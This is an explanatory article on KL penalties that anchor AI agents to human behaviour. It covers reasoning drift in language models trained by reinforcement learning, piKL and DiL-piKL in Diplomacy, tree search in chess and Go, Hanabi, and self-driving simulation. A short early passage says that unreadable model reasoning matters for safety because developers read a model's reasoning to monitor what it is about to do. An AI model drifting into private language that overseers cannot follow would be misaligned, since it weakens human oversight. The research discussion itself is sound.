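Training on a fixed body of text, by contrast, limits drift, because the model must fit that text at least as well as it did at the start, and its fit would suffer if it stopped producing sentences that occur in the text. The limit can be extremely high, since it depends on the output for which human language and the training text differ most. Both results concern how far training allows a model to drift, so a particular supervised run may still drift further than a particular reinforcement learning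 run, as Sullivan and Koller point out.

In experiments with three small models on school mathematics problems, only Qwen's reasoning was as easy to follow after reinforcement learning as after supervised training. Before training, Qwen often gave the right answer first but then invented new questions and answered those too. Learning to stop accounted for about two thirds of its improvement under reinforcement learning. Llama and Gemma, the two models that drifted, had almost never solved a problem before training. Supervised training made them more accurate than reinforcement learning did, but the difference in readability remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

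The drift was mild. In one problem, grooming a dog costs $100 before a discount, and the Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" before it reached the correct price. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. The Gemma model wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", then added 20 and got the correct total of 120. This could be a phrase that has taken on a new meaning, or muddled arithmetic by a very small model.

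Sullivan and Koller's result also calls for caution because they compared the models trained by reinforcement learning with those trained on worked solutions, not with the models before training. Worked solutions teach a clear, regular style, so part of the difference may come from supervised training making the reasoning clearer rather than reinforcement learning making it worse. In addition, the readers who had to guess the answers were small language models, not people.

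Larger models have produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the phrase "Ear illusions" and stray quotation marks. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that some leading models did considerably worse when the unreadable parts of their reasoning were removed, which suggests those parts were useful to the models. Unreadable reasoning matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is about to do.

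### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller prove that for any limit on drift, a model with a somewhat looser limit can get more reward. They conclude that developers will have to accept more and more drift as they train models on harder problems.

To earn the highest possible reward, a model must give the best answer every time. People give other answers at least occasionally, and the KL divergence is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that people write. A model that earns the highest reward has therefore drifted infinitely far by this measure, and any model kept within a finite limit could earn slightly more by giving the best answer more often.

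But the theorem holds even if the reasoning does not change at all. Suppose that people who solve a problem make a slip in writing down the final answer one time in ten, whatever their reasoning was. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do, with the same probabilities, but gives the right answer 99% of the time. Its drift is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}\approx 0.14.$$

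If the model is right 99.99% of the time, its drift is 0.60, and the drift grows without limit as its error rate approaches zero. Someone reading the model's reasoning would not notice any difference.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they think it still counts. They argue that if a model wrote the usual mistaken reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, its words could no longer mean what they mean to us. That is a fair point about such a model, but if one person in ten writes a correct and clear solution, a model can instead improve by learning to write that solution nearly always. At 99%, its drift would be about 3.8, far more than in the example above, even though every sentence would be plain English. The measure therefore does little to distinguish a model that has stopped making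 human mistakes from one that has stopped using human language.

The theorem therefore does not show that better reasoning has to become unreadable. It also does not establish how much a given limit would reduce reward, which Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested experimentally.

To make the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, more readable, DeepSeek's researchers first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. They tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters, which mixed languages more and more during training without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, with about the same results in mathematics and slightly worse results in programming. Sullivan and Koller regard this loss as support for their theorem, though the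 loss was small. The reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so a model could earn it in full while using English words in a private sense.

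## How does piKL seek reward while staying close to human play?

For one agent with fixed rewards, a formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty. But in a game, the reward for an action depends on what the other players do, and they are seeking reward too. Jacob and colleagues designed the piKL algorithm for this case in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*.

In its original form, piKL is a planning method that leaves the networks unchanged, whereas the methods described so far train a network. Before each move, it simulates many rounds of choices by all the players, penalises every player for departing from human behaviour, and draws the agent's move from the result. The researchers tested it mainly on no-press Diplomacy, where players need help from people they cannot talk to.

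### The rules of Diplomacy

Seven players each control one European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players begin with three or four units (armies and fleets) and can build more as they capture supply centres. A player who holds 18 centres wins.

Each turn, all players secretly write an order for every unit they own, then reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so battles depend on support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France orders a unit from Paris into Burgundy, Germany orders a unit there too, and neither gets in. If France also orders its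 army in Marseille to support the move, it has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille on the same turn, the support fails and Burgundy stays empty.

Players can support anyone's units, and they need to because one power is rarely strong enough to win alone. In no-press games, support is also a signal. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes players who propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. A newcomer who did not know these conventions would miss the offer.

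When a game ends in a draw, as many do, the researchers score each player by the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of these squares for all players. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders, one for each unit. Bakhtin and colleagues report an average of 26 valid orders per unit in their paper on DORA. Three units therefore have about 17,600 possible combinations, and 17 units have about 10<sup>24</sup>. No program can consider that many, so piKL considers at most 30 likely actions per player, taken from an imitation policy.

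### From hedge to piKL

piKL builds on Hedge, which favours the actions that would have done best so far. Let $Q^{t-1}(a)$ be the average reward that action $a$ would have earned against the other players' actual choices in the first $t-1$ simulated rounds. In round $t$, the player's policy is

$$\pi^t(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}}\right),$$

where $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to sum to 1. The temperature $\kappa$ controls how strongly the player favours the best action so far. It starts high, so that a few lucky rounds do not decide the matter, and falls over time, for instance as $\kappa_t=1/\sqrt t$.

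Nothing in this formula favours human behaviour. Jacob and colleagues therefore change what each player is trying to maximise. For player $i$, with policy $\pi_i$, anchor $\tau_i$ and anchor strength $\lambda_i$, the new goal is

$$\mathcal U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

The first term is the expected reward when the others use the policies $\pi_{-i}$. The second is the familiar penalty. Running Hedge on this goal gives the piKL update, here in the form that Bakhtin and colleagues use in their 2022 paper on human-regularised play:

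$$\pi^t(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\ln\tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right).$$

As the simulation goes on, $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. This is the earlier solution for fixed rewards, with the fixed reward replaced by the average reward against the other players.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each chooses left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Human drivers choose right 90% of the time, so the anchor policy chooses right with probability 0.9. We set λ = 0.5 and $\kappa_t=1/\sqrt t$, and follow one of the drivers.

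In the first round the driver has no information about rewards and chooses each side half the time. Suppose the other driver happens to go left. Left would have earned 1 and right 0, so for the second round the two exponents are

$$\text{left: }\frac{1+0.5\ln 0.1}{1+0.5}\approx-0.10,\qquad\text{right: }\frac{0+0.5\ln 0.9}{1+0.5}\approx-0.04.$$

Exponentiating and rescaling gives a 52% probability of choosing right, compared with only 27% under plain Hedge. The table continues the calculation, with the other driver choosing right in the next two rounds.

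| Round | Other driver's choices so far | Average reward for left, right | Chance of right under Hedge | Chance of right under piKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | left | 1, 0 | 27% | 52% |
| 3 | left, right | 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 71% |
| 4 | left, right, right | 0.33, 0.67 | 64% | 79% |

In round 3 the rewards are tied, so Hedge chooses each side equally often, while piKL still favours right, the side people usually choose. If both drivers keep using piKL, their play can settle only where each chooses right about 98% of the time. They then follow the convention more strictly than the people they are modelled on, because going left rarely brings a reward when the other driver usually goes right.

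A weak anchor doesn't guarantee this. With λ = 0.1, the two drivers can also settle on the left, choosing right less than once in a thousand rounds. A driver who expects the other to go left loses a full point by going right, and the penalty for leaving the anchor is too small to outweigh that loss. Which convention they reach depends on early luck, much as it does in ordinary self-play.

### Large λ, small λ and a uniform anchor

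In the piKL update, a very large λ produces the anchor policy, and λ = 0 produces plain Hedge. Whether a value is large depends on the game's scoring. In Diplomacy, where a win is worth 1, 0.1 is fairly large. In Hanabi, where scores go up to 25, Jacob and colleagues needed values of 10 or 20 to match human moves well.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, $\ln\tau(a)$ is a constant and drops out when we rescale. The policy is then proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, and the players converge to a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed this in 1995 as a model of imperfect players, who often make small mistakes but rarely large ones, and who expect the same of everyone else. With λ = 0.1, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one is 37% as likely to be chosen.

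The quantal response model accounts for how much reward a mistake loses, but not for which mistakes people tend to make. It treats two equally good actions as equally likely, even if nobody has ever played one of them. piKL is a quantal response model with an added human anchor, which gives more probability to actions that people play more often.

### How far the policy can move

Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far piKL can depart from its anchor, for any number of players and any mixture of shared and opposing interests. After $T$ rounds, a player's average policy $\bar\pi^T$ satisfies

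$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi^T\,\|\,\tau)\le\frac1\lambda\left(\frac{R^T}{T}+D\right).$$

$D$ is the largest possible difference in reward. $R^T$ is the player's regret, or how much more the best single policy would have earned in hindsight, counting the penalty. The researchers show that with a suitable learning rate, regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of $T$, so $R^T/T$ shrinks towards zero, leaving a limit of $D/\lambda$.

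The limit holds because a player could always use the anchor itself, which incurs no penalty. Any other policy earns at most $D$ more in reward, so it can do at least as well as the anchor only if its penalty, $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is no more than $D$.

The actual distance can be far smaller than the limit. In the driving game with λ = 0.5, the limit is 2 and the drivers settle at a distance of about 0.06. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which excludes no strategy, since even a driver who always goes left is only 2.3 from the anchor. In Diplomacy, λ = 0.001 gives a limit of 1,000. The theorem therefore guarantees little at the low values of λ where the Diplomacy agent plays best, and experiments are the only way to find out whether such an agent still behaves like a person. A second theorem, for two-player zero-sum games, limits how far piKL ends up from a Nash equilibrium.

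### Why tree search already has an anchor

Chess and Go programs had been using a similar penalty for years, although their designers did not think of it that way. In Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program explores possible continuations from the current position one at a time. It starts with a prior, a network's guess at how likely each move is. At every position it explores the move with the highest value of

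$$Q(a)+c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of move $a$ so far, $\tau(a)$ its prior probability, $n(a)$ the number of visits to it, $N$ the total number of visits and $c$ a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the prior favours and the search has neglected. The program then plays moves in proportion to their visits.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that these visits approximate the policy that maximises

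$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),\qquad\lambda_N\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt N}.$$

To see why, suppose we increase $\pi(a)$, the share of visits that goes to move $a$. The penalised total then rises at a rate of $Q(a)+\lambda_N\,\tau(a)/\pi(a)$. Since $\pi(a)$ is roughly $n(a)/N$, the second term is the exploration bonus. Each new visit therefore goes to the move that currently raises the total fastest.

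Suppose two moves have prior probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer move is better by 0.3 points on a scale from −1 to 1. After 50 visits, the formula gives the rarer move a probability of 12% with $c=10$, about a third with $c=2$, and 79% with $c=0.5$.

AlphaZero still does not play like a person, because its prior comes from self-play. The penalty keeps it close to its own network, and it weakens as the search gets longer. To get a human-like player, Jacob and colleagues used a prior trained on human games and stopped the search after 50 visits. The KL term in tree search puts the anchor first, the reverse of piKL's order, so it penalises the search more for abandoning a move that people play. The researchers did not find that this difference mattered much for their purposes.

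Tree search was not an option in Diplomacy because the players move at the same time. It can settle on one good move, but a player in a simultaneous game may have to randomise to avoid being predictable.

### Chess and Go

For chess, the researchers used Maia, a family of networks each trained to imitate players of a given rating on the website Lichess. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games. They then added tree search to these networks and measured how often the program's first choice matched the move a person had made, and how often it beat the same network without search. The chess columns are for the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. Draws count as half a win.

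| Anchor setting $c$ | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: wins against the raw network | Go: human moves predicted | Go: wins against the raw network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | not applicable | 57.8% | not applicable |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

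As $c$ falls to about 2, the program gets stronger and also predicts human play better. Below that, its predictions get worse. The gains in prediction are small, at most about one percentage point, but well beyond the margin of error of roughly 0.1.

The likely reason is that people also plan. An imitation network predicts a move without looking ahead, while a strong chess player works out some of the consequences first. Consistent with this, search improved prediction by only 0.2 points for players rated 1100 but by 1.1 points for those rated 1900. For the 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about two points in the slowest games, where they had more time to think. KataGo predicted at most 43% of the professionals' moves, so strength alone does not produce human-like play.

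The value of $c$ that best predicts people's moves isn't always the one that best matches their skill. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used the same kind of anchored search to simulate people building houses in a computer game. With $c=50$, the simulated builders predicted individual human actions best but finished only 65% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. With $c=10$, they finished 82% but predicted actions much less well. The final version used $c=30$.

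### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent looks one turn ahead. The imitation policy proposes up to 30 actions for each player, and a value network, also trained on human games, estimates every player's final score after any combination of these actions. The agent runs 512 rounds of piKL on these candidates, with the imitation policy as the anchor, and plays from the average policy. The versions without an anchor also depend on human data, because they use the same candidates and value network, so comparing them with piKL shows the effect of the penalty.

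In the first test, one agent played against six copies of the imitation policy, so an agent as good as that policy would have scored 14.3%. In the second, the researchers filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight different agents. The last column shows results from the same pool for RMBot, an unanchored agent that uses another equilibrium-finding method.

| Anchor strength λ | Score against six imitation agents | Score in the mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
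|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 (Hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy and, according to the paper, scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher than Hedge, 52.7% to 46.5%, and was about 6% better at predicting people. Agents trained by self-play were much worse at prediction, and one of them, DORA, matched 29.1% of human orders.

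piKL's penalty can raise an agent's score because it applies to all seven players in the simulation, which makes the forecast of the other six more accurate. Hedge models those six as playing for reward alone, so an agent that relies on it can do badly when they follow human habits instead. In the first test, though, the opponents were copies of the anchor policy, so conditions were about as favourable to piKL's forecasts as they could be.

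Against the mixed pool, piKL's advantage over RMBot almost vanished. At λ = 0.001, piKL scored 32.9% and RMBot 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The gap of 1.6 points is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. At the other four anchor strengths, piKL did no better than RMBot, and at λ = 0.1, where its play most resembled people's, it did far worse. The pool included agents that search for equilibria as well as agents that imitate people, so accurate forecasts of human play helped less.

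The results on predicting human moves are clearer in Hanabi, where search without an anchor matched 25.3% of human moves and the imitation policy matched 63.6%. Anchored search matched at least as many human moves as the imitation policy and scored higher in games with copies of itself.

### DiL-piKL: one λ for others, another for oneself

An agent that uses a single λ for everyone has to compromise between predicting people and winning. In Diplomacy, a value near 0.1 worked better for predicting people, and one near 0.001 worked better for winning. People also differ from each other, and the same person may play one turn carefully and the next on impulse.

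Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single λ with a probability distribution. In DiL-piKL (short for distributional lambda piKL), each simulated player draws a new λ every round and applies the piKL update with that value. Each λ can be treated as a type of player, and the higher the λ, the more closely the player sticks to human play rather than pursuing reward. The other players know how common each type is but not which type they face.

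Modeling people as a mixture of types also gives serious mistakes a higher probability than a single λ would. Suppose the anchor gives two actions equal probability, and the worse one scores 0.2 points less. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, a player chooses the worse action about 3% of the time, almost always when λ is 0.1. A single λ of about 0.057 gives the same 3%. But if the worse action scores 0.4 points less, its probability is 0.09% with the single λ and 0.45% with the mixture, nearly five times as high.

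After the simulation, the agent chooses its own move using a low λ, even though it modelled the other players as a mixture that includes strongly anchored types. For most of a Diplomacy game, Bakhtin and colleagues used the four values above in the simulation and 0.0001 for the agent's own move. They used higher values for both on the first turn so that the agent would vary its openings as people do.

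The agent can earn more reward by using a smaller λ for itself than for its simulated partners. If people do play close to the anchor, the most rewarding policy is a good reply to that behaviour, and copying their mistakes would only lose points. The agent still follows human conventions where they matter, because its simulated partners follow them. In the driving game, two drivers with λ = 0.1 could settle on the left. This can't happen if one of them models the other as having λ = 0.5. A partner with λ = 0.5 would go right 55% of the time even if it expected to meet only left-hand drivers, so going right earns more reward.

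DiL-piKL lets its simulated players avoid serious mistakes, which makes them somewhat stronger and closer to real people than the imitation policy is. An agent that instead calculated the best response to the imitation policy itself would learn to exploit blunders that people seldom make, and would do worse than expected against a human who plays sensibly.

### Putting piKL inside self-play training

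When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced Hedge with DiL-piKL but still used networks trained only on human games, the agent scored only slightly better against a population of other agents. A planner that looks one turn ahead relies on its value network to judge where each move leads, and the network can learn only a limited amount about this from human games.

Self-play can supply more, but the value of a position depends on how the players will continue from it, and self-play values are based on how the agents continue. Suppose France is safe only if Germany supports it in a way that unanchored agents have learned to expect from each other. Their value network will rate the French position highly, but a person playing Germany would not know to give that support. Even a planner with a human anchor would steer towards the position if it relied on these values.

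The researchers therefore put DiL-piKL inside the training loop that had produced DORA, and called the result RL-DiL-piKL. The networks start from human imitation, and training then repeats these steps:

1. The policy network proposes candidate actions for each player in the current position.
2. DiL-piKL runs on these candidates. It uses the current value network to judge the outcomes and a human anchor that never changes.
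3. The value network learns to predict the average value of the next position under the resulting policies, and the policy network learns to predict those policies.
4. The players choose actions from the results, with a randomly drawn λ, and the game moves on.

In step 3, the training target for the value of a position $s$ is

$$r(s)+\gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a)),$$

where $r$ is any immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, $a$ is a combination of all players' actions, $\sigma(a)$ is its probability under DiL-piKL and $f(s,a)$ is the position it leads to. Because $\sigma$ stays close to human play, each value comes to assume that the next turn will be human-like. The next position's value makes the same assumption about the turn after it, and so on to the end of the game.

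These values are also based on better play than the imitation policy would produce. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of stalemate lines, defensive positions that hold only if the defender gives the right orders every turn. The imitation policy makes too many errors to hold such a line reliably, so a value network that estimated outcomes under that policy would underrate the position.

The random λ in step 4 exposes the networks to situations that arise from both habitual and calculating play. This lets the policy network propose human-like actions for the other players, as well as stronger ones for the agent itself, when the finished agent plans.

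Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents this way, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Against a population of other programs, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High scored 28%. DNVI, which also started from human imitation but had no anchor during self-play, scored 15%, and DORA scored 13%. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves accurately as it grew stronger during training. DNVI became steadily worse at predicting them, so starting from human behaviour was not enough to preserve it, as in the language games.

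These scores somewhat favour anchored agents, because five of the eight programs in the population used DiL-piKL and most of the rest relied on human imitation. Both versions of Diplodocus also did well in a tournament with people, which is better evidence.

Researchers have since used fixed human anchors in reinforcement learning outside Diplomacy. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses four Hanabi agents, trained with a KL penalty towards an imitation policy, as stand-ins for human partners in tests. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the penalty to simulated driving, over 20 billion steps of self-play. This penalty measures distance from the anchor in the situations the agent itself reaches, so it can affect the agent's behaviour even if those situations are rare or absent in the human records. However, its guidance there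 is only as good as the imitation policy's guess about what a person would do.

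## Do anchored agents do better with humans?

The best evidence about play with people comes from a Diplomacy tournament and from trials of the card game Hanabi. In the tournament, anchored agents scored about twice as much as an agent trained by self-play alone. In both games, they also scored slightly higher than unanchored agents that had practised against a model of human players, but those differences could be due to chance. Driving studies have larger samples, but they use recordings of human drivers.

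### Superhuman against one opponent, ordinary against six

DORA learned no-press Diplomacy by self-play, without any human games. Bakhtin and colleagues invited leading players from the website webDiplomacy to play the two-player version, France against Austria, and let them practise against DORA as often as they liked. Five of them played official games, including the player ranked first. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after the researchers corrected for luck in its random choices.

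In the seven-player game, an equal share is 14.3%. A single DORA averaged 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that plans one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. A single SearchBot averaged 1.1% against six DORAs.

DORA did no better with a second DORA that the researchers trained from a different random start. A single copy of one agent playing among six copies of the other scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which agent was alone. So DORA seems to struggle in any group whose conventions it has not learned, whether or not those conventions come from people. Such mismatches are damaging in Diplomacy because a support order works only if it names exactly the move the other player makes. Two allies who disagree about which unit should attack gain nothing from each other's help.

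### A human start without an anchor

As a remedy, Bakhtin and colleagues also tried training the networks on human games first and then letting self-play improve them. In one version, the network that proposes candidate moves kept learning from self-play. In the other, a frozen human policy proposed the moves during training games. The table shows how one such agent scored among six human-like programs as self-play went on. DipNet is an older agent that only imitates people.

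| Agent | Training updates | Among six SearchBots | Among six DipNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human start, frozen proposals | 50,000 | 36.3% | 45.6% |
| Human start, frozen proposals | 100,000 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Human start, frozen proposals | 300,000 | 28.4% | 35.9% |
| Human start, learned proposals | 100,000 | 20.5% | 30.6% |
| Human start, learned proposals | 300,000 | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 11.0% | 22.8% |

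Starting from human play helped a great deal, but the benefit shrank with further self-play. The agent with frozen proposals did worse among SearchBots in the last row than in the first, by about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. The drop for the agent with learned proposals could be due to chance, although that agent was already far behind by 100,000 updates.

The human start determines only the first moves the agents consider. After that, each update depends on how the current copies play. Suppose France and Germany can attack Burgundy in two equally good ways, and people nearly always choose one of them. If the search happens to favour the other for a while, the network learns to propose it more often, and the copies learn to expect it. Nothing in the reward favours a return to the human choice, and a human move that drops off the candidate list may never be tried again.

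Freezing the proposals keeps human moves on the list of candidates, but the value network still learns what positions are worth when copies of the agent play them out. A fixed anchor penalises the same departure from human play equally at update one and update 300,000. Without an anchor, the researchers got their best results by stopping training early, which limits drift but also gives up whatever else the agent might have learned from self-play.

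### The Diplodocus tournament

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and all players were anonymous. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid people by the hour rather than by results.

Two of the agents, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, had trained by self-play with a human anchor. The third was DORA. The fourth, BRBot, had learned an approximate best response to the imitation policy, so it trained against human-like partners but was not penalized for departing from human play itself. Each agent played 50 games.

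| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 players, including the agents, who played at least five games. Elo ratings adjust for opponents' strength and the country each player drew. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one had played two games and the other only one.

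DORA played about as well as an ordinary member of the field. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so with DORA averaging 13%, the six people who faced it averaged (100 − 13)/6, or 14.5%. DORA's result was poor only compared with its success in the two-player game.

Diplodocus-High finished 14 points ahead of DORA, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Its four-point lead over BRBot had a standard error of about 5.7 and is not by itself evidence of a difference. Scores vary so much between games that a true gap of four points would be two standard errors from zero only after about 400 games per agent. The researchers say the results do not show a difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, or that Diplodocus is better than the best people. One person averaged 25% over 13 games and another averaged 22% over 57.

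The comparison with BRBot is the most relevant to the anchor. DORA used no human data, so its low score shows the value of human data but not of the penalty. In the larger test among programs, BRBot scored 18% and Diplodocus-Low scored 29%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the test somewhat favoured anchored agents, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain in games with people.

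The contractor who ran the tournament also ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than the rules specified. Everyone was anonymous, so people could not recognise an agent from one game to the next and learn its habits. The tournament measured how agents do among strangers who are playing to win, and nobody was training against a particular agent.

### What three experts noticed

The researchers then gave three expert players records of the games. Each expert judged seven games by each agent, one for each country, without knowing which agent had played them. No two experts saw the same games.

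All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest, while the third called it very weak and preferred Diplodocus-High. The expert who admired Diplodocus-Low most also ranked BRBot above Diplodocus-High. With seven games per agent, an expert's opinion could depend heavily on a few good or bad positions.

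The experts said that DORA picked fights with several neighbours at once and seemed surprised when they retaliated. One thought it did not allow for players being vindictive. An agent that has only played with copies of itself has little reason to expect a player to sacrifice their own score to pursue a grudge.

BRBot instead kept offering support to everyone, which one expert considered no better than offering it to no one. Another saw it support moves that let other players take its own supply centres. Perhaps such offers had worked against the imitation policy, which could not grow suspicious as a person would. One expert also complained of meaningless support orders from Diplodocus-Low. The other two praised how it signalled to allies, although one of them found its reasons for switching alliances so predictable that a player might exploit them.

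### Half an hour of human driving

Diplomacy agents had tens of thousands of human games to learn from. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* studies how little human data is enough, using nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo recorded on public roads. An agent scores +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Nothing in this reward favours ordinary driving, so an agent could, for example, drive in reverse.

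The researchers trained imitation policies on ten minutes to 30 hours of driving. They used each policy as a fixed anchor for self-play that lasted about 63 years of simulated driving. In the test, the trained agent drove one car in 10,000 new scenes while every other road user followed its recorded path. The researchers counted all collisions and, separately, those the agent caused.

| Human data for the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
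|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no anchor) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring agents to 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, beyond which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. A leading model trained by imitation alone caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes with 30 minutes of data, and still in 1.6% with 52 days.

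However, the overall success rate hardly changed, because the agent with the 30-minute anchor left the road more than twice as often as the unanchored one, which cancelled out its reduction in collisions. With only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% even though at-fault collisions fell. By subtraction, collisions the agent did not cause rose from 0.6% to 2.5%.

A likely reason for that rise is that recorded drivers do not react. If the agent brakes where the original driver kept going, the recorded car behind hits it, whereas a real driver would often slow down. Anchored agents did drive more slowly, averaging 64 steps to finish a scene compared with 38 for unanchored ones. But recordings may also exaggerate the danger of unanchored driving, since real people would sometimes brake for a car that cuts in.

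Agents that drive well among recorded cars may not drive well among drivers who respond. Agents trained directly against recorded traffic caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of these tests, fewer than the anchored agents, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. The anchored agents had learned among partners who reacted to them, but they also had trouble in crowded situations. In the 200 hardest scenes, their at-fault collision rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%.

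Other researchers disagree about how much an anchor limits an agent. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a much larger imitation model, because agents that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. *TerraZero* (2026) trains without demonstrations and argues that imitation penalties tie an agent to the recorded driving instead of letting it explore. This objection is weaker when the penalty still lets the agent pursue reward. In the Waymo scenes, anchored agents drove much better than the imitation policies that anchored them, so they had not simply copied those policies' mistakes.

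### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which partners give each other hints and try to play the cards in each of five colours in order. A team can score at most 25 points, and under the standard rules it scores zero if it makes three mistakes.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an agent for this game called piKL3. They started from an imitation policy trained on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena, then used human data in three steps:

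1. They ran piKL with several anchor strengths to simulate human-like players of different skill levels, and trained a model to copy them.
2. They trained the agent to play well with that model, with a weak penalty for moves that people rarely make.
3. During a game, the agent searched ahead before each move, mainly to avoid blunders in unfamiliar positions.

The comparison agent was a best response to the imitation policy, with no anchor. It scored 23.19 with that policy, while two copies of the policy scored only 19.72 together. This gap made the researchers suspect that the agent had learned to exploit the policy's quirks.

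The researchers recruited 56 people of varying skill and matched each with both agents and with an expert human, in random order. None of the participants knew which partners were programs. To help disguise the agents, the researchers made them pause longer over difficult moves.

| Human player | With an expert human | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
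| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The two agents differed by less than half a point overall, with standard errors of about 1.3 points each, and the unanchored one did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players. Both scored higher than the expert humans, but piKL3's lead of 2.6 points over them is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference if we treat the games as independent. Experts did far better with other experts, probably because they shared well-known conventions.

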